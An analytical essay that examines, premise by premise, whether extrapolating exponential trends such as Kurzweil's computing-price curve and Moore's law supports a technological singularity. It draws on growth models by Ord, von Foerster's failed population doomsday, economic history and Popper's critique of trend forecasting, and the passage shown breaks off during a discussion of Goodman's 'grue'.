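# Does extrapolating exponential trends in technology support a singularity?

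## The argument from exponential trends, premise by premise

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence quickly rises far beyond the human level and technical change outruns human control. The most popular of several arguments for it extrapolates an exponential trend. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades, and some people conclude that a few more decades of such growth will bring about the singularity.

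Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, did the most to spread this argument. He calls the pattern behind the graph the law of accelerating returns. He presented it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and restated it in a 2001 essay, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes him as expecting an AI by 2029 that can "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045, he says, people will have multiplied their intelligence a billion-fold by merging with machines, which is what he means by the singularity.

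### Kurzweil's law and his dates

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Kurzweil argues that progress in both speeds up through positive feedback, because each stage supplies the tools for building the next. He adds a second feedback loop for technology, which attracts more money as it becomes cheaper and more useful. His main evidence is a plot of how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, based on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year when he wrote. The growth rate was therefore growing too, a pattern he calls double exponential.

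Nordhaus's independent measurements in *The Progress of Computing* (2001) support part of this. He found that computer performance per constant dollar grew by 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every nineteen months. But he found little improvement, perhaps a factor of ten, over the whole century before the Second World War. Kurzweil's three-year doubling would have produced a factor of a thousand between 1910 and 1940 alone. Both data sets show very fast growth in the electronic era, but they differ on the mechanical era, which Kurzweil needs to support a law of evolution rather than just a fact about electronics.

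Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a short calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from his 2005 book. He projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's purchases would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about his estimate for all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, as *Halfway to the Singularity* recounts, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's purchases would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. Kurzweil places the singularity at that point. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere once the axis is rescaled, so the date depends on his choice of threshold, which AI Impacts calls a guess.

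The argument also depends on the curve bending upward. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in thirteen to fifteen years takes thirty doublings, one every five or six months. Yet when Kurzweil discussed his 2024 book on the radio programme Science Friday, he described the record as an "absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means growth at a constant rate. His figures in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* run from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to half a trillion recently. That makes 56 doublings in about 84 years, or one every year and a half. Kurzweil still points to the graph when asked about timing, as in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, but if the line stays straight at that slope, $1,000 will not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his 2005 threshold, until the late 2070s, about three decades after 2045.

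### Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

Kurzweil regards Moore's law, the best-known exponential trend in technology, as one part of his longer curve. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, first stated it as an observation about costs. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects spoil too many chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that components were cheapest at 50 per chip. He noted that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

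Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If x₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T).

If x₀ = 50 and T = 1, the number of components doubles ten times in ten years, growing by a factor of 1,024 to 51,200. Starting from 64 would give 65,536, which is close to Moore's figure. If T = 2, the number doubles only five times in ten years and reaches 1,600. The number of components is a technological parameter, a measurable property of a technology that can be tracked over time. The constants x₀ and T are coefficients, which have to be estimated.

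Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had doubled every year, as he had forecast, and had grown 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", above all to layouts that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He thought it might yield only another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, a slowdown that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the curve alone.

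### The five premises

To get from a curve like Moore's to a singularity takes five premises. Kurzweil does not number them, but he needs them all.

1. A technological parameter has grown exponentially.
2. It will go on doing so.
3. Nothing else that the outcome needs stays flat.
4. The parameter governs machine intelligence.
5. Rising intelligence speeds up its own growth enough for a singularity.

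He replies to most of the obvious doubts. He says growth will continue because new technologies take over from exhausted ones. He responds to the worry about flat parameters (things the outcome depends on that grow slowly or not at all) by pointing to other exponentials, in memory, communications and DNA sequencing, and he writes that the singularity will come from the interplay of many technologies, not from computation alone. He calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level capability and expects to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. To support self-acceleration, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would begin by making themselves even more intelligent.

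Each of these premises could be false while the rest are true. Computing power could keep doubling for a century without anyone learning how to turn it into intelligence. Machines could become intelligent but then improve only at a steady pace, because each improvement takes more effort than the one before. Even a good price curve is evidence only for the first premise and, with some further argument, for the second.

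### Loose and strict senses of "singularity"

What the premises must show depends on what "singularity" means. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* collects nine meanings from the literature. Three concern growth: accelerating change in technology at large, which is Kurzweil's sense; technology that speeds up its own improvement; and the intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems make still smarter ones. Other authors mean the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, a shift to a new form of organisation, or a crisis caused by growing complexity. A few mean the inflexion point of a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling, so for them the singularity is when progress begins to slow down. The ninth meaning is infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg says few people,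 if any, find plausible.

In the strict sense, a singularity is a date at which a growth model goes to infinity. This happens under hyperbolic growth, where the percentage growth rate rises with the level. In the loose sense, a singularity is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Kurzweil claims only the second and says explicitly that growth rates "remain finite", so the objection that infinite knowledge is impossible doesn't apply to his claim. But anyone who uses the loose sense should specify how far beyond the human level machine intelligence must rise, and within how many years. Otherwise almost any sustained growth will eventually count as a singularity.

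### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good reached a similar conclusion without using a graph or a doubling time. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that building the first such machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, which charts of chip density don't measure.

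In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later gave the argument a form that is easier to attack. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, where "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He expects AI because the brain is a machine that people will one day be able to emulate, and because unguided evolution has already produced human-level intelligence. He expects AI+ to follow because most ways of building AI, such as machine learning, leave room for improvement.

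The step to AI++ comes from Good, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He admits that the thesis could fail. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence led to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

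Every step also includes the clause "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He does not let the term cover everything that might prevent a singularity, since that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. He counts resource limits as defeaters but concedes in a footnote that one could also say a system without the resources never had the capacity. The trend argument has no such clause, and its third premise rules out a shortage of any slow-growing input.

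Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work and that human-level AIs take over the work. After one doubling they think twice as fast and need only one calendar year for the next, then six months, then three. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + …) add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite value. Chalmers grants that physics would halt the process before then, though possibly far above the human level. Either explosion could happen without the other. Only the argument for a speed explosion depends on an observed doubling time. It also assumes that thinking is the only part of the work that takes time, although physical steps such as pouring concrete for a chip factory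 would not speed up with the designers' thinking.

Chalmers gave hardware trends little weight. He wrote in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI and that hardware extrapolation was "not a good guide". In his view, nobody had come close to the right algorithms, and he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Algorithms have changed a great deal since then, but he is still right that a trend in hardware prices can predict when AI will arrive only if hardware is what holds AI back. Sandberg adds that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor dispute an intelligence explosion. Therefore, neither refuting the trend argument nor finding a close exponential fit affects Good's argument.

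### Which quantities, and which coefficients

A natural response is to ask which parameters extrapolation should start from. Answering that requires finding out which quantities matter and estimating the coefficients that link them.

Writers disagree about which quantity is accelerating. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, lists intelligence (Good), computations per second per dollar (Kurzweil), and, from others, the growth rate of the economy, its total output, and the energy that flows through a system relative to its mass. Moore's 1975 paper is a better model because he split one curve into three causes and asked how much further each could go.

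Chalmers distinguishes two ways one quantity can track another. The first quantity strictly tracks the second if a rise in the first always goes with at least a proportionate rise in the second. It loosely tracks the second if a high enough value of the first guarantees any given level of the second. The difference affects predicted dates for a singularity. If each doubling of computing raised intelligence by 10 percent, computing would track intelligence loosely but not strictly, and it would take more than seven doublings of computing to double intelligence.

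Estimating such coefficients from a trend line is harder than it looks, and Kurzweil's own model shows why. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes V for computing speed per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and assumes

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

More knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add knowledge faster. Combining the two equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where W is knowledge. This is exponential growth at the rate c₁c₂, with a doubling time of 0.693/(c₁c₂). If computing per dollar doubles every year, then c₁c₂ is 0.693 per year. We can estimate this product from the record, but not either coefficient alone. To get the double exponential, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, which grows independently.

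It also can't show that the feedback exists. Sandberg describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a constant number of people, without help from computers, add knowledge at a steady pace, and each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power. This gives the same exponential curve as Kurzweil's basic model, but the two predict different futures. In Kurzweil's, computers already drive the research, and growth stays exponential. In Moravec's, growth becomes hyperbolic once computers take over the research, which leads to a singularity in the strict sense. Statisticians would say the strength of the feedback is not identified, meaning that many values of its coefficient fit the data equally well. To identify it, someone would have to measure the links directly, for instance how much faster research goes when researchers have more computing power.

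The five premises require several coefficients of this kind. For continued growth, these are the growth rate and the height of any ceiling. Whether a flat parameter holds back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The step to machine intelligence depends on how much intelligence increases for a given increase in computing. Self-acceleration depends on the returns exponent. The speed of progress is proportional to the current level raised to this exponent. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later recast Good's argument in similar terms, as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system uses its intelligence to increase its intelligence.

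## Which kinds of growth lead to a singularity

If computing power doubled every year for a century, it would be about 10³⁰ times greater than it is today. That increase is finite, and it would remain finite however long the doubling continued. Exponential growth therefore never produces a singularity in the strict sense, in which a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Such a singularity requires the percentage growth rate to rise, and even a rising rate isn't always enough.

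### Exponential growth and thresholds

An exponential curve has no "knee", the point where people often say it turns sharply upward, because it has the same shape everywhere. If a quantity doubles every year, its growth rate is always 100 percent a year, but on a ten-year chart the curve stays in the bottom eighth for seven years and then seems to shoot up. On a twenty-year chart, those first ten years look flat, and the sharp rise seems to start around year seventeen.

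An exponential can still cross a threshold. A quantity with a doubling time of T years grows M-fold in T·log₂M years, so it needs about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold and twenty to grow a millionfold. Even linear growth could take machine intelligence past the human level, as Kendiukhov (2020) points out in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, so the shape of the curve affects only when the crossing happens.

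When growth is exponential, an error in the threshold changes the crossing date fairly little. With a doubling time of eighteen months, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by five years. But some thresholds are much more uncertain than that. Kendiukhov cites estimates of the human brain's computing performance that range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. Growing from the lowest estimate to the highest would take 38 doublings, or 57 years.

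If computing power grows exponentially and doubles in the year before it matches the brain's, it also doubles in the year after. Any sudden acceleration would have to come from something that changes at that point, such as machines taking over the research that improves them.

### The returns exponent

The simplest model of such feedback makes the speed of progress depend on the level already reached. If A is the level and A′ is the speed at which it grows, then

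A′ = k·A^r,

where r is the returns exponent. When r = 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, doubling the level less than doubles the speed. A still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls: r = ½ makes A grow with the square of time, and r = 0 gives a straight line. When r is above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic.

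In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explains what determines r in a model that economists have adapted to AI. The model assumes that AI systems do all the research on AI and that the amount of hardware is fixed. A is the systems' computational efficiency. Increasing it is equivalent to adding researchers, but two effects reduce the benefit. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the coefficient β measures this effect. The result is r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β.

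The date at which a hyperbolic curve diverges follows from the model. Let A₀ be the starting level and g = k·A₀^(r−1) the initial growth rate. Dividing the equation by A^r and integrating from the start gives

(A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r)) / (r − 1) = k·t.

With r above 1, the term A^(1−r) shrinks to zero as A grows. The left side therefore approaches a finite value, and A reaches infinity at

t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1)) = 1 / (g(r − 1)).

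The whole curve is A(t) = A₀·(1 − t/t*)^(−1/(r−1)). If A is doubling every year at the start, g is 0.693. The curve then diverges after about 7 years for r = 1.2 and after about 29 years for r = 1.05. For r = 1 it never does. The first few years look very similar, as these multiples of the starting level show:

| Years | r = 1 | r = 1.05 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.21 | 5.07 |
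| 5 | 32 | 45 | 368 |
| 7 | 128 | 259 | 44 million |

After two years, the r = 1.05 curve, which diverges in year 29, is only 5 percent above the exponential curve, which never diverges. The two kinds of growth are even harder to tell apart in practice, because nobody knows the initial growth rate exactly. An ordinary exponential that doubles every 11.6 months reaches 4.21 after two years, the same value as the r = 1.05 curve. At the one-year mark the two differ by about 1 percent, and few measures of technology are precise enough to detect that.

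Past growth may provide no information about r. In Kendiukhov's model, people design the machines until the machines are as intelligent as they are, and the machines then take over the design work. He uses processor performance as a rough stand-in for intelligence, with a doubling time of eighteen months, and supposes that machines start at a hundredth of the human level. Growth is exponential for ten years. After the takeover, r is 2, and machine intelligence goes to infinity in another 2.16 years. He offers these figures only as an illustration. Growth during the first ten years would be the same whatever the value of r after the takeover. Kendiukhov suggests watching for a rise in the growth rate before machines reach the human level, since the takeover is unlikely to be instantaneous.

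### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the power-law model, everything faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Suppose that the speed of progress is any positive function f of the level, so that A′ = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the total time needed to reach infinity:

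t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

The curve has a singularity if the integral is finite, and not otherwise. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function also has to stay above zero all the way up, or growth stalls.

The most important case in between is A′ = A·log A. Write u for log A. Then u′ = A′/A = u, so u grows exponentially and A grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential. The integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which increases very slowly but without limit, so A does not reach infinity in finite time. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes the integral finite and produces a singularity.

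Ord suggests that A·log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total, because they benefit a little from one another's work. He later discovered that Kurzweil had proposed the same form in 2003, with the same justification, and had preferred it because it avoids infinity.

A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite at every date. The blow-up condition depends on f all the way to infinity, and faster growth higher up can offset slow growth over one range. Measuring r above 1 over some range is evidence for a singularity, but it can't establish one without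 strong assumptions about f beyond that range.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models progress as a series of ideas that arrive at random times, at a rate that depends on the level reached so far. The condition for an explosion is the same integral as Ord's. If the arrival rate rises as any positive power of the level, an explosion happens with probability 1, and randomness affects only its date. If the arrival rate levels off, an explosion has probability 0.

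Whether progress looks exponential or leads to a singularity also depends on how it is measured. If A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If A goes to infinity on some date, log A does too, but other changes of measure can remove the singularity. For example, if a system stops making mistakes, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only rises to 100 percent. A singularity in mean time between failures would be real but unremarkable, and we could infer nothing from it about skills that the test leaves out.

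### Why the feedback loop has to get shorter

A differential equation assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up the next, but real feedback takes time. Developers train a system, the system helps design its successor, and the developers then have to train that successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

A singularity is impossible if the generation time is fixed, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. For example, A′ = A² reaches infinity at a finite date if feedback is continuous, but the same rule applied in steps of fixed length produces a double exponential. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) makes a similar point about models in which inventions arise from combinations of earlier ones. These models produce singularities only when the modeller replaces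 discrete steps with continuous time.

Ord proves that a stepwise process has a singularity only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up to infinity. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both, because each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the generation time still shrinks to zero, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum, so even multiplying A by 2^A on every trip would not produce a singularity. If the nth trip took 1/n^1.01 years instead, adding just 1/n to A on that trip would produce one. The random model fits this result. It can explode because the average waits between ideas can shrink towards zero.

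Ord thinks real generation times will almost certainly stop shrinking. Some of the loops that improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines. Designing better training takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but this contributes only a small part of what makes a system better, and its gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. If generation times approach a minimum while each trip around the loop still multiplies A by a fixed factor, growth settles into a faster exponential. Ord sketches a path that starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as automation shortens the loop, continues exponentially at machine speed, and finally levels off. A hyperbola might fit the second stage well but not the stages after it.

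This is a strong argument against a singularity in the strict sense, but a weak one against a singularity in the loose sense. Suppose the loop takes a day at its shortest and each trip doubles A. At that speed, A would grow by a factor of about 10¹¹⁰ in a year, and would run into physical limits just as surely as under true hyperbolic growth. Ord warns that speeding up research only tenfold would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve never changed. He also admits that his categories describe what happens as A or time goes to infinity, and that any real process will stop following the model before then. For his purposes, the useful quantity is how short the loop can become, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report it.

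### Infinity on 13 November 2026

History has already tested one forecast of a strict singularity. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that gave a date for infinite human population. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population overcomes natural hazards more effectively and grows faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

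N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the returns exponent, r is about 2.01. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by 7 percent. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before the end, and the denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026.

The exact date was partly for show, since the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years. The day would also have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) notes. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, writes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never revealed whether he meant the paper as a warning, a satire or a trick. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports the Edinburgh epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse's view that von Foerster designed the equation to produce this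 result. The equation does guarantee a doomsday, because it allows the growth rate only to rise with population, so fitting it to the data could only determine the date.

Even so, the curve did well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographic projections. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, finds that population was ahead of the curve as late as 1994, about halfway to doomsday, while IBTimes UK dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993. After that the gap widened quickly. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for the start of 2000, 10.9 billion for 2010, 27 billion for 2020 and 205 billion for 2026. The doomsday date has now passed, and the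 Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction much earlier than the total population did. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), the rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian report, puts the peak in the early 1960s. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which passed 2.1 percent around 1980. Population has grown more slowly than required ever since. But it had previously grown faster than required, so the total stayed on or above the curve for more than another decade, which hid the model's failure from anyone comparing only the totals.

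The link between prosperity and births changed. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had grown faster because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because people chose to have more of them. Once more children survived, families had fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is roughly the cut that von Foerster and his students said would hold population steady. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. No curve fitted to population totals up to 1958 included the fall in the birth rate, and a demographer could have anticipated it only by studying why people have children.

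An exponential curve fitted to the same record would not have given a doomsday date, though some reports on the anniversary, including UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, describe von Foerster's model as exponential.

### Acceleration in the economic record

Three decades after von Foerster, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) gave the population hyperbola an economic explanation. In his model, as Sandberg sets it out, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, because more people have more ideas. Better technology raises output. Population then grows until output per person is back at subsistence level. If L is population, these assumptions lead to

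L′ = c·L²,

where c is a constant. The returns exponent is 2, almost exactly what von Foerster had found by fitting a curve.

In the model's terms, the loop broke because people stopped turning extra output into more children, even though ideas still raised output. Sandberg describes a suggestion by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that parents now invest more in fewer children, who each contribute more to technology, so technology could continue to accelerate without a growing population. Sandberg adds that extremely rapid growth would become likely if minds could be copied, as AI or brain emulation might allow. Economic output could then buy more thinkers again. This is a reason to take the model seriously, but it depends on what AI could do, and the old population figures aren't evidence about that.

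Similar curves can have different causes. Bellina and colleagues fit hyperbolas to lists of milestones in the history of the universe and of life, such as the Cambrian explosion, and these hyperbolas diverge in 2027 and 2029. Some writers have treated these and the population curve as one process, although they require different models because the hyperbola describes the rate of milestones in the lists and the number of people in the population data. Milestones may also seem to become more frequent simply because people who draw up such lists today remember recent events better.

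World economic output also depends on how much each person produces, so it could in principle have kept accelerating after population growth slowed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that over the long run, the percentage growth rate of output increased roughly in proportion to output itself. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* claims that an ancient Egyptian with modern methods could have extrapolated the falling doubling times and predicted infinite output in the early twenty-first century. But the acceleration ended around 1960, at about the time population growth peaked.

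Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds a statistical model of accelerating growth with random shocks, which yields a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. Starting from world output in 2019, the model makes an explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2047. It fits the past well, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. But Roodman concedes that the forecast conflicts with the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the past two centuries, and that infinite output essentially contradicts physics. When he adds natural resources to the model, the explosion can end in a collapse. He therefore reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a prediction of endless growth.

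A reply in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* estimates that since 10,000 BCE the growth rate of world output has risen in proportion to output to the power 0.55, which makes r about 1.55. By the formula for t*, if we ignore random shocks, output would have to be growing by 1/(28 × 0.55), or 6.5 percent a year, in 2019 to diverge 28 years later. The world economy has been growing at about half that rate. At 3 percent, the same exponent would put the divergence around 2080, or later if growth slowed.

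The economist Robin Hanson (2000) models the same history as a sequence of exponential modes instead of a hyperbola. He compiled a series of world output that goes back two million years and identified three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Output never becomes infinite in this model. Another mode could still bring a singularity in the loose sense, and Hanson suggests that the pattern weakly points to one in which output doubles within days. But the record contains only two transitions, which is very little evidence about when a third would come or how large it would be.

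Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, doubts that the data can support a long hyperbolic trend. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost nothing to show that this continued an older acceleration, and thinks a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well. Most figures for earlier times are extremely unreliable, and Garfinkel traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single source. Modern scholars have largely had to guess the figures that Slate Star Codex's Egyptian economist would have needed, and no Egyptian had them. Hanson reports that the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose series he started from, filled the gap between about 1500 and 1850 by assuming a relation between income and population, and based his figures for before 10,000 BCE on forty-year-old speculations. A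 model that links population to output may fit such a series well partly because its compiler assumed a similar link.

The dispute is still open. According to the reply to Garfinkel, he sometimes equates hyperbolic growth with a growth rate exactly proportional to output, although a growth rate proportional to any positive power of output leads to a singularity. Rejecting Kremer's version therefore does not rule out the others. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that the past fits accelerating growth reasonably well, but ambiguously. Better estimates for antiquity could show whether the Industrial Revolution continued an older acceleration, but not whether that acceleration has resumed or will resume. That depends on whether anything now drives acceleration as a growing population once did.

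## When past growth is a reason to expect more

The second premise of the trend argument is that the growth will continue. Inferring this from past growth is induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no number of past cases logically guarantees the next. But nobody can plan without induction, so we need to know which records of growth support a forecast, and how far ahead.

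Transistor counts are a good test case. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's P100 had 15.3 billion in 2016. That is almost 23 doublings in 45 years, or about one every two years. In 2016, someone could have used this record to forecast one more doubling by 2018, or ten more by 2036.

### Trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development from which we can predict its future. His main target was Marxism. In sections 27 and 28 he argued that historicists mistake trends for laws. A law is universal, so it applies wherever its conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints his example of a thread. If it is a law that threads of a certain kind break under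 any weight above one pound, and somebody hangs two pounds on such a thread, it follows that the thread will break.

A trend doesn't allow such a deduction, because it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Popper's example is Marx's observation that the means of production, such as factories and machines, accumulate over time. Popper would hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised anyone studying a trend to keep trying to imagine conditions that would make it disappear. He wrote that historicists can't do this, and called their failure a "poverty of imagination".

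The exercise is easy for transistor counts. Their growth requires transistors that can still shrink or chips that can get bigger, and customers and investors who will pay for increasingly expensive factories. Moore did the exercise in 1975 and lowered his forecast because he noticed that clever layouts could add little more. The growth also depends on people believing in the trend. The semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law as its road map and spent huge sums to keep up with it, so the law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. A target that a whole industry pays to meet is a better basis for a forecast than a pattern in past data alone, but only while the industry can afford it.

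Popper went further and denied that trends can support any scientific predictions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, is more lenient. He distinguishes predictions, which follow from laws and known conditions, from forecasts, which assume that the conditions behind a trend will persist. Forecasts of population work reasonably well over short periods. Over longer ones, some condition is more likely to change, and it may be one nobody has thought of. Jordan adds that a successful forecast shows only that the trend persisted. By that standard, sixty years of Moore's law are not evidence for a general law of technological evolution.

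The historian Henry Adams made the mistake half a century before Popper described it. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, and turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" that he later applied to thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. He put the doubling time for coal at ten years, which implied about 4,000-fold growth between 1904 and 2024. Actual growth was roughly tenfold, partly because oil and gas replaced coal in many uses.

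Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the part of history that depends on future discoveries, because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Believers in a singularity usually answer that they don't need to know what the discoveries will be. Fisher and Severini quote Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who helped to popularise the idea, as writing in 1983 that the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". Forecasting an outcome without knowing the details is sometimes possible. An insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones, because it has records of millions of similar lives. Forecasters of computing have only one history to work from.

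*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about a singularity on the border between two kinds of prediction that Popper distinguished. A prophecy is a forecast of an event that people can't prevent, such as a typhoon. A technological prediction describes what people would have to do to get a result, such as how to build a shelter that will withstand the typhoon. Forecasts of computing power are easier to defend as technological predictions. For example, engineers can check piece by piece the claim that if companies keep doubling their spending on chip factories, transistor counts will double three more times. Without the condition about spending, the forecast would leave out an assumption that could turn out to be false.

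The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper never showed that laws of social development can't exist or that we can't know them. Even so, anyone who claims to have found such a law needs evidence beyond the trend that suggested it.

### One record, many continuations

Even if the relevant conditions hold, a past record is consistent with more than one continuation. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

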